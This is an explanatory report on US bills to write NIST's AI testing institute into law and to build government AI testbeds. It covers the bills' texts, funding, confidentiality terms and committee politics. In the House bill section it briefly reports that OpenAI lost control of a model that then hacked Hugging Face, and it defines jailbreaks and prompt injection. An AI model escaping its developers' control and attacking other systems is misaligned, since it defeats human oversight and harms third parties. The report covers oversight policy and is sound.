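# Bills to write a voluntary federal AI testing institute into law and build government AI testbeds

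## The federal AI testing institute and how a bill gives it a legal basis

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Developers provide their models under voluntary agreements, and no federal law requires them to take part. The Commerce Department created the institute without a federal law establishing it. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced bills to write the institute into law and bills to build testbeds, which are controlled facilities with computers, data, tools and staff for measuring AI systems under set conditions.

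NIST, founded in 1901, maintains the country's reference standards for quantities such as length and time, and publishes technical guidance on subjects from building safety to cybersecurity. It has almost no regulatory power and cannot fine a company that ignores its guidance. Companies follow the guidance because customers, courts or other agencies expect them to. This makes AI developers fairly willing to talk to NIST, but it also means the institute, as part of NIST, inherits no power to compel them to cooperate.

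### Origin, survival and two new names

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI systems and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute a few days later at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*.

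An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. President Trump canceled President Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which ended the compulsory reporting duty on developers. The voluntary testing institute continued because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST under powers over measurement research that NIST already held, and the department did not undo that decision.

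In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* says the new name reflected the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth of the technology. The department also changed the institute's priorities. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the institute would now be industry's primary government contact for testing and joint research.

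Much of the earlier work continued, including guidelines, model evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers, but the emphasis changed. The institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes evaluations that concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems and looks for backdoors in them. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd duty for a testing laboratory.

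The title of that page is the institute's third name. In the fall of 2026 the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The institute, then called CAISI, became CAISSI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, pending in the House, would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with the older abbreviation CAISI.

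### What the institute lacks without a statute

The name changes matter mainly for how easily they were made. When a body rests on an executive decision, current officials set its duties and can change them without a vote or a hearing. They can also change who oversees the work. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the arrangement might lead to altered or muted findings. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. By then the institute had stopped publishing its test reports, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

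The government can also set the terms of testing without publishing them. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the text. A statute could define the institute's duties publicly and require reports to Congress, but only if its drafters included those requirements.

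Funding is a separate weakness. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 but set no minimum. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much, by ABC News' figures.

Hiring is also difficult because people who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more at the company that built it, and ordinary federal recruitment is slow. NIST has a special, temporary power to hire what the law calls critical technical experts. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would extend that power through 2035, according to the unofficial summary at Congress.wiki. The House bill would cap the number of these experts at the institute.

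A Commerce secretary could close the institute by memo, but if Congress created it by statute, only another statute could abolish it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill, bases much of his case on this point. He told a hearing that it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at the same hearing that Congress should put the institute into law. But Obernolte praised its evaluations of models as a toolbox for the regulators of particular industries, while Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, the work he thinks NIST does best. Congress would have to decide in the statute how much weight to give each task, or leave that to the Commerce secretary.

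A statute protects an institute from abolition much better than from neglect. Congress created the Education Department by statute in 1979, but the Trump administration still removed much of its staff in 2025. An ordinary statute also would not have steadied the AI institute's leadership in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

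### Codifying, authorizing and appropriating

News reports often use "codify," "authorize" and "appropriate" interchangeably, but the differences between them determine what a bill would do. Codifying the institute means establishing by statute a body that so far exists only by executive decision. An authorization is a law that creates a program and may cap its funding but does not provide the money. An appropriation is a law that provides money for a program in a given fiscal year, which for the federal government runs from October 1 to September 30.

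The House bill would codify the institute and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Enacting the bill would not itself provide any of that $120 million, because Congress would still have to pass an appropriation for each year. If Congress repeated the fiscal 2026 amount, the institute would have a permanent legal basis but at most $10 million to spend that year, under an authorized ceiling of $20 million.

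Obernolte called the amount his own bill authorized "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, or $600 million over the six years. A higher authorization with the same appropriation would still leave the institute with $10 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, thought the figure should perhaps be higher still, but in his opening statement he also asked for an authorization that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". Authorizing a sum does not spend it, but the members who write appropriations can see from it what the expert committee considers reasonable, and opponents of spending can attack it.

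The institute has an appropriation but, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, no formal authorization from Congress. The bill would provide an authorization but no appropriation. House rules discourage spending on unauthorized programs, but the House often waives them, and the institute can spend appropriated money without an authorization. The bill is therefore not needed to start the institute's funding. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government's present capacity is insufficient for extreme risks from frontier AI. It proposes an enlarged institute with dedicated high-security computing, which Congress would have to fund through appropriations.

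### From introduction to signature

Obernolte worked with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on the Great American AI Act, which appeared in 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors publish to collect comments. Congress cannot act on a draft until a member introduces it as a bill. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the institute for three years.

A new bill gets a number, starting with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. Bills about NIST go to the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chair largely decides whether a bill goes any further, and most don't. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members debate amendments and then vote on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation.

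A committee can approve a bill on one day and formally report it on another. The Senate energy committee voted for the Department of Energy AI Act on November 19, 2024 and reported it on November 21, when the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, according to the action list in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Being on the calendar makes a bill eligible for debate but does not guarantee further action, and this bill advanced no further.

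After one chamber passes a bill, the other considers it from the start. H.R. 3679, a bill about resources from NIST, passed the House on February 23, 2026. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to CongressDocket. Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

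Few bills pass on their own, so sponsors try to attach theirs to a larger one. They usually choose the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Supporters of the Future of AI Innovation Act tried this in 2024 but failed when a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected. Cruz now chairs the Commerce Committee, which has the new version of the bill.

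Bills lapse if they have not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors of the pending bills have a few weeks left before they must introduce them again. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats already debating, in late November, how to set AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

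### Voice votes and unanimous consent

Congress settles much of its minor business by voice vote. The presiding member asks those in favor to say "aye" and those against to say "no", then judges which side has won. Congress records the result but not how each member voted. Members can ask for a recorded vote instead, so a voice vote usually means that no opponent thought the question worth a count, which is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the measure.

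The House Science Committee used both voice and recorded votes in its markup of the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, 2026. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists a complete replacement text from Obernolte and amendments from Democrats Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee as passing by voice vote. Members took a recorded vote on the bill itself, which the committee reports as 29 to 0. The recorded vote is much stronger evidence of support than the voice votes because it put 29 members of both parties on record for the bill.

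House voice votes often take place under suspension of the rules, a faster procedure that limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Leaders use it for bills they expect to be uncontroversial, and the House used it to pass H.R. 3679.

The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks that the bill pass, and if nobody objects, it does, often within a minute and with hardly anyone in the room. If anyone objects, the majority leader can still bring the bill up in the regular way, but ending debate against determined opposition takes 60 of the 100 votes and can use up days of floor time. Leaders rarely give that much time to a bill about a small technical office. Senators usually tell their leaders privately that they would object, a practice called a hold, so the public record may show no opposition to a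 bill that one senator has blocked.

### Where the four main bills stand

The Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute into law. The TEST AI Act would have NIST and the Energy Department build testbeds together, and the Department of Energy AI Act would have given the Energy Department its own AI program. None of the four has a floor vote on record. As of mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* showed no action on that House bill after its June markup. Modern Action, an unofficial tracker, listed the Future of AI Innovation Act as still in committee in late August. The latest event it listed was a "star print", a corrected reprint of the text. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1633* listed the TEST AI Act in the same committee in July.

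| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main dates | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Young (R), Cantwell (D), Blackburn (R), Hickenlooper (D) | First version 2024; current version introduced February 26, 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee approved the 2024 version; current version in committee |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte (R), Foushee (D), Babin (R) | Introduced June 18, 2026 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026 |
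| TEST AI Act of 2025 (S. 1633) | Luján (D) | Introduced May 7, 2025 | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) | Manchin (I), Murkowski (R) | Introduced July 10, 2024 | On the Senate calendar November 21, 2024; House Science Committee approved a House version on September 25, 2024; both lapsed in January 2025 |

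## The Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate

The Future of AI Innovation Act would write the institute into law and add a testbed program, prize competitions and an international coalition on standards. Its sponsors from the start have been Democrats Maria Cantwell of Washington and John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They introduced the first text in April 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a replacement that July, and the sponsors introduced a third text on February 26, 2026. The committee made the deepest cuts to testing in its 2024 replacement, when Joe Biden was president and Cantwell chaired the committee, before the sponsors adapted the 2026 text to the Trump administration's policy.

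### The institute's duties

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the current text, would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the institute's name until the fall of 2026. Its mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". This is mostly about improving how others test AI. One of the 17 listed functions covers the institute's own assessments of AI systems.

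Several of the functions match what the institute already does. It would support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and check whether industry and academic metrics work. It would also build a capacity for blue-teaming, in which specialists review a system's security and suggest repairs. Other functions cover watermarks for AI-generated content and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. The bill also includes less related tasks, such as keeping a list of occupations that need AI training, studying weak points in the supply of computer chips and examining how the government could use AI against fraud. This is a lot for an office with at most $10 million a year, and the bill does not rank the tasks.

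Unlike the House bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act does not specify how much money the institute would get, so the amount would be entirely up to the members of Congress who write appropriations bills.

The bill would also require little reporting. NIST's director would send Congress an annual report, but only on the contributions of a consortium of companies, academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups that the institute would consult every quarter. The bill would not require the institute to tell Congress what its tests found, so enacting it would not restore the test reports that the institute has stopped publishing.

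### What "voluntary" governs

The word "voluntary" appears in the heading of the part of the bill that covers the institute, and it refers to developers' participation. Companies could ignore the institute's best practices and technical standards, and they could choose whether to provide information or enter their models in the government's test program. The bill would, however, require NIST to establish the institute and the testbeds.

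The institute could assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", so it could test a released model without the developer's consent. It would need an agreement with the developer to evaluate a model before deployment, because it could not otherwise get access to the model.

All three texts contain a clause denying NIST's director any new enforcement authority. The clause limits only the powers granted by the section on the institute, so Congress could still make testing compulsory through another law, and an agency that already regulates an industry could adopt the institute's methods as requirements.

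Developers would also decide which of their material is confidential. That material would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records, and only the company and the institute could see it. The institute could release aggregated results without identifying details. These terms would probably make companies more willing to share unreleased models. They would also give a company a strong argument against the release of a bad result that names its model.

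### A testbed program shared by three agencies

The bill would give the head of NIST and the Secretary of Energy a year to set up the testbed program together, in coordination with the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. The program would connect the national laboratories with NIST, private companies and an NSF pilot project that gives researchers computing power and data for AI work.

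The agencies would write automated tests that other people can repeat. They would work out how much computing each test needs and, where practicable, design tests for large, medium and small computing budgets. They would give priority to tests for security risks, including AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories for these tests. They would also consider whether the tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone create a pandemic.

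Under this program, companies could submit foundation models, as well as AI agents and robots that use them. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The bill covers these submissions in a single sentence, which lists no tests, sets no passing score and does not require publication.

NIST would have to pay for much of what it used, because the national laboratories would supply computing, testbeds and expertise under reimbursable agreements and the Commerce Department could not spend the Energy Department's money. "The Secretary" may waive reimbursement, but the clause does not specify which secretary, a problem because one department would be paying the other. The confidentiality clause is also flawed. It allows only the company and NIST to see confidential material, which, read literally, excludes the Energy Department even though it would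 jointly run the program. The sponsors carried both faults over from the committee's 2024 text.

After three years, the agencies would evaluate the program by how well it encouraged collaboration and how much it promoted the use of AI in government and business. They would not have to assess whether the tests found anything dangerous. The program would end after seven years, but the institute would have no end date.

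### Standards abroad, prizes and hiring

The bill would have NIST seek coalitions with "like-minded" governments on technical standards for AI. Member countries would need to be highly advanced in science and technology and to protect intellectual property adequately. Another aim is to get international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States. China could not join a coalition until the US Trade Representative found that it had kept the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Four officials would then have to justify cooperation with China to Congress.

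The prize competitions, which the bill calls grand challenges, cover many subjects, from microelectronics and ship propulsion to detecting fentanyl at the border. The 2026 list also includes research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on how to control and steer AI systems. Safety research has a clearer place among the prize topics than among the institute's duties. But the prizes are optional and depend on appropriations, and the program would end after five years. Only American companies, citizens and permanent residents could win.

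A related part of the bill, on government data, would require the White House science office to identify 20 datasets as priorities. Agencies could then decide whether to create or improve them. This is weaker than what MeriTalk reported, which was that the bill would require science agencies to make at least 20 curated datasets public.

NIST can currently appoint up to 15 people under its special power to hire critical technical experts. The bill would raise the limit to 30 and extend the power through 2035. The limit applies to NIST as a whole, so the institute would have to share the positions with NIST's other laboratories.

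Another hiring clause would instead make it slower to borrow outside experts, which an institute that cannot match industry salaries has good reason to do. The clause covers "temporary fellows", which the bill defines broadly to include contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a fellow did any AI work under the bill, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would not perform functions reserved for government officials. The agency's inspector general would audit the arrangement every year and record who pays the fellows.

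### The objections in committee

The committee took the bill off the agenda of a markup in May 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). By late July the committee's leading Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the new agenda. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) described one that would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order and similar documents, and required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. No other senator had cosponsored that amendment.

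Cruz gave his reasons at the markup on July 31, in remarks published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He accused large AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it. In his account, the companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and applaud rules that shut out smaller competitors. He said the dangers were theoretical because "we've never actually seen such damage from AI". He also argued that heavy regulation would let China win the AI race. He wanted "incremental and targeted" laws instead, such as his own bill against fake intimate images.

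He applied the same argument to the institute, calling it radical and "run by White House political officials and members of big tech", MeriTalk reported. Cantwell replied that the institute was developing voluntary guidelines and tests and would bring private and government experts together to promote voluntary standards. Young said that voluntary standards would leave room for innovation "while accounting for potential risks".

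These replies answer the charge of heavy regulation well. Lawyers at Covington had already written on Inside Global Tech that the bill concerned innovation, not regulation, and its text supports that view. A small developer would have no obligations to the institute, so it is hard to see how the bill itself would shut anyone out. The sponsors did less to answer the charge of capture. Two days before the markup, more than 45 technology companies, industry groups and AI safety advocates had urged passage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* noted that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week. Large developers would help shape standards that could later become compulsory, and the bill has no rule to stop them dominating the consortium.

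The sponsors did not all want the same things from the bill. Blackburn's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* mentions Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is in her state, along with new materials, border security and fentanyl, but not testing models for danger. The bill's many parts gave senators several reasons to support it, some of which had little to do with the institute.

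### What the committee adopted

Cruz tried to remove the section establishing the institute and to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit authorization from Congress. Both attempts failed, and DLA Piper found that the committee rejected most of the Republican amendments along party lines. The committee then approved Cantwell and Young's substitute version of the bill by voice vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows a recorded vote of 19 to 7 that day on another AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would provide computing for researchers. Members were evidently willing to request recorded votes, but none of them, including Cruz, requested one on this bill.

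He did win some changes. The best documented is a clause that would have required the White House science office to issue a directive on AI policy within seven days of enactment. Part of the directive concerned general statements about race and sex, such as the idea that one race is superior to another. The rest would have directly affected testing by barring federal agencies, including NIST in its voluntary guidance, from recommending that developers design AI systems to prevent "disparate impacts" (worse outcomes for a protected group, such as women or a racial minority) or check for them before release.

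The clause on temporary fellows was also added while the bill was in committee. It fits Cruz's complaint about industry staff in government, and Transformer reported that the committee adopted several of his amendments.

The sponsors' own substitute removed more of the bill's testing work. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) prints the original and the committee's text together, with the original struck out. In the April version, the institute's functions included measurement research on model safety and "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations" with the Energy Department and other partners. The institute would also have evaluated how foundation models behave after other developers retrain them, and developed ways for agencies to track harm from AI. The committee's text omits all of these functions and the post of institute director,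 although a later clause still refers to a director.

The committee also cut back the voluntary test program, replacing the seven tasks in the April text with the one-sentence offer that remains in the bill. Those tasks included measuring bias, looking for unexpected behavior and, if the officials in charge thought it appropriate, publishing reports for a general audience.

The institute could still have run these evaluations under the committee's text, since it would assess AI systems and the text's list of its functions was not exhaustive. But the April text would have made regular capability evaluations part of the institute's job by law. The later texts would have let a Commerce secretary have the institute mainly write guidance instead.

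### The attempt to pass it in late 2024

In August, after the committee approved the bill, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called passage that year unlikely because the summer recess and the election left little time. Mintz and DLA Piper both thought the bill's provisions might be included in a larger year-end bill, and DLA Piper named the defense authorization act as a possibility.

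Supporters had a strong reason to pass the bill quickly, because the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order and observers doubted that the institute would survive a change of president without a statute. After Donald Trump won in November, Republicans expected to control the Senate from January, so opponents needed to block the bill for only a few weeks to kill it. Cruz and a few other Republicans kept it out of the defense act.

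Cantwell formally reported the bill on December 18, four and a half months after the committee's vote and about two weeks before that Congress ended. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that it then went onto the Senate's calendar and no further. By then the sponsors included the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). He controlled the Senate's schedule but did not bring the bill to a vote. With so little time left, the bill could realistically have passed only by unanimous consent, which one objection from Cruz would have blocked.

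### The 2026 text compared

According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the reintroduced bill reflects the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. The table compares the three texts.

| Clause | April 2024 | Committee text, 2024 | February 2026 |
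|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Kind of AI development and use to promote | "Safe" | "Reliable and secure" | "Secure" |
| Regular capability evaluations | Listed as a function | Not listed | Not listed |
| Voluntary model tests | Seven tasks, with optional public reports | One-sentence offer, now including agents and robots | Same as committee text |
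| New enforcement power | None | None | None |
| China and the standards coalition | No clause naming China | Barred until it meets trade commitments | Same as committee text |
| Prize competitions | At least three prizes or similar investments | Optional | Optional, with more topics |
| Directive against equity policies | None | Included | Dropped |
| Nonprofit foundation to support NIST | None | Included | Dropped |

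The 2026 text names the Action Plan only once, as a guide to choosing government datasets, but the plan's influence is clearer in the additions. The standards coalition would promote approaches to AI governance that favor innovation and "counter influence from foreign adversaries". Congress's audit office, which already had to report on regulations that hold back AI, would also look for energy and infrastructure laws that "unduly burden" AI. The text drops Cruz's directive on race, sex and equity, probably because Republicans saw less need for it once Trump's appointees ran the agencies.

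The ten new functions give the institute more work but no new power to test. It would hold meetings twice a year, prepare a toolkit for responding to cyberattacks that involve AI, and help federal agencies conduct their own evaluations. Under two of the functions, it would examine safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The 2024 texts already had the institute develop tools against attacks on AI systems, but they mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats only under the testbed program. Examining safeguards does not require the institute to test any particular model, and the company would still decide whether to provide an unreleased one.

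The sponsors' summary does not reflect these changes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* says the institute will develop "clear transparency documentation standards" for AI systems. The April 2024 text included such guidelines, but the committee removed them that July and the 2026 text does not restore them. One heading in the summary still uses the name AI Safety Institute.

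Supporters of the 2026 version gave different reasons for backing it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expected federal evaluation standards to build trust and speed up the adoption of AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that American leadership means nothing if people cannot trust the models, and wanted Congress to follow the bill with a law on AI's effects on workers. The Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group, pointed out that the institute's British counterpart has ten times the staff and far more money. This gap is a good argument for a larger appropriation, but the bill would not provide one.

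Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the institute the government's core in-house capacity for measuring frontier AI. He said the bill reflected a "clear, bipartisan and cross-government consensus". But Cruz tried to strike the institute from the bill in 2024, and as chair he now decides whether the committee takes up the bill.

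## The House bills to write the institute into law

In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved its first bill to write the institute into law. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have authorized $10 million for an AI center at NIST and a consortium of outside groups to support it. It would also have extended NIST's special hiring power from 2027 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The budget office sent the estimate on December 18, the day Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill, and both bills lapsed about two weeks later.

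Obernolte introduced its successor, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), in June 2026. The House bill would require the institute to test AI itself, while the Senate bill would mostly have it help others do so. But the House requirement would last only five years, and the bill would bar every level of government from using the information companies share to regulate those companies.

The bill has two main versions. Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18, and a week later the House Science Committee replaced it with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), plus three smaller amendments. The committee's record of the session, *Full Committee Markup*, describes the replacement as making "conforming and technical changes", but the replacement also changed which AI systems the bill covers and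 who could sign an agreement, and it dropped a duty to publish standards.

### Voluntary agreements and the systems they cover

The institute's director would have to evaluate AI systems from American and foreign developers and set up a process for voluntary agreements. Under an agreement, the institute could run classified or unclassified tests for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Classified testing is useful because testers may need secret information to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons.

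The bill does not tie testing to a model's release. A company could decline to sign an agreement, submit only models that are already on the market, or release a new model before the institute had finished testing it. Outside testing organizations could also sign agreements, because the bill covers any entity with a demonstrated ability to "develop or evaluate" the relevant systems.

The committee's version bars entities located in a foreign adversary from the agreements, which means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea under the defense law it cites. The institute could still test their models without an agreement. MeriTalk described one such test, which compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with American models. The restriction depends on location, so it isn't clear whether it would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

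Much of the bill applies only to systems that meet a definition the institute would have 180 days to publish. Obernolte's original used the term "covered frontier system" and would have had the director specify the capabilities a system needed to qualify. The committee changed the term to "covered artificial intelligence system" and tied it to "national or economic security implications". A small model that designs proteins might now qualify even if it is far less capable overall than the leading chatbots.

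Leaving the definition to the institute avoids writing into law a technical threshold that could soon be out of date. It also lets a director define the term so narrowly that the duty to evaluate covers very little. The committee's version requires the director to coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The original version left the choice to the Commerce Department, so the change gives the White House a formal part in deciding what the institute tests.

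The bill promises confidentiality to "covered entities", but for up to six months nobody could be sure which companies that term included. The institute would have to exist within 60 days of enactment and have a director within three months, so it could be running before the term was defined.

### Attacks on models and misbehavior by models

The director would also have to evaluate and improve defenses against seven kinds of threat. These threats include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards; prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read; and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by questioning it repeatedly. The list mostly concerns people who attack or misuse a model, and it omits models that act on their own against their developers' wishes.

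Valerie Foushee, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Most of the amendment dealt with child safety assessments, and the committee's record mentions only that part.

The omission looked worse within a month, when OpenAI disclosed in July that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Obernolte cited the incident at a hearing as proof of the institute's urgency, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would probably let the institute study such a case, because the director must also assess any potential "security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" resulting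 from AI. But a director with little interest in misalignment could meet that duty with other work.

The committee adopted three amendments that bring the bill closer to current concerns about AI. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote the broadest, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Under it, tests conducted through the agreements would also cover the risks of autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. The institute would evaluate this only "as considered practicable and appropriate". Whitesides also had the institute track how much AI can contribute to scientific breakthroughs.

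Foster's amendment has the institute support voluntary standards for testing AI agents, which act on their own toward a user's goal. It also applies to agents outside the institute's definition. Foushee's other amendment adds testing that helps people explain and interpret how covered systems work.

### What the institute could publish

Under the bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to, so the bill would not reverse the institute's decision to stop publishing its test reports. The original version would have required the institute to consult AI developers and then publish the standards, guidelines and best practices it supports. The committee removed that requirement too, although NIST's laboratories could still publish such material under their existing powers.

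Any reports the institute published would go through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use for their own. The committee added this clause, which might make it harder for political appointees to rewrite a finding, but it applies only as far as the director considers it "practicable and appropriate".

Information that a company provides would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the institute could not make it public without the company's consent. The bill does not settle whether a test result counts as the company's information. If the institute tested an unreleased model and found that it gives accurate help with a biological weapon, the institute could argue that it may publish the finding because it produced it. The company could reply that the finding reveals confidential information about a model it supplied on the promise of secrecy. A cautious director would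 probably ask for consent, so the company might be able to block publication in practice, even though the bill does not clearly give it that power.

Congress would learn somewhat more than under the Senate bill. The Commerce secretary would report every year on the institute's budget, priorities and staffing gaps, and on how American AI compares with that of foreign adversaries. The report would also cover new AI capabilities that affect national or economic security, including ones the director expects in the coming years. It would not have to name a model or disclose how any company's system performed.

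### The ban on regulatory use

The same clause would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information a company shares to regulate the company's related activities. The argument for this is that the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and a company's lawyers would be reluctant to approve sharing evidence of a flaw if a regulator could use it against the company.

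The ban would also leave the government with information it could not act on. In the biological weapon example, the institute could warn the company and propose a repair. Even if the company ignored the warning, a regulator with power over its product could not base an order on the confidential information the company had supplied and would need evidence from another source.

Even then, the regulator might face a challenge, because the ban covers the information however a government obtained it. A company could give the institute an internal safety report and then argue that a state may not act on the same report after getting it under state law. Courts might well reject this broad reading, but the bill has no exception for information that a regulator obtains independently. Without one, companies have a reason to shield damaging material by sharing it with the institute.

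The committee made this problem slightly worse by deleting a sentence from Obernolte's original, which stated that nothing in the section would modify any regulatory requirement to report information to a government agency. That sentence would have helped a state answer the company's argument, at least for its reporting rules. The committee also deleted two other rules of interpretation, one of which stated that the section gave no agency any regulatory authority.

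The ban applies only to regulation, so it would not stop the Defense Department from using the information to decide which model to buy, or an intelligence agency from using it to assess a threat. It also does not clearly cover the institute's own test results or methods. This may be how Obernolte reconciles the ban with his description of the institute's evaluations as a toolbox for regulators. Regulators could run the institute's tests under their own powers, but they could not use the documents a company gave the institute in confidence.

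A separate clause provides that the section gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Like its counterpart in the Senate bill, the clause only does not grant this authority, and Congress could still grant it later. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* overstates the clause by describing it as prohibiting the institute from exercising such authority.

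The bill could lead to such a proposal, because it would let the Commerce secretary study whether to make the institute a separate agency within the department and recommend changes to its authority and funding. The study is optional, but the secretary would have to send any completed study to Congress within 30 days.

### Fifteen experts and a five-year life

The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts for the institute outside the normal federal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. These positions would be separate from the 15 that all of NIST now shares. A separate allotment could suit the institute better than the Senate bill's larger shared limit.

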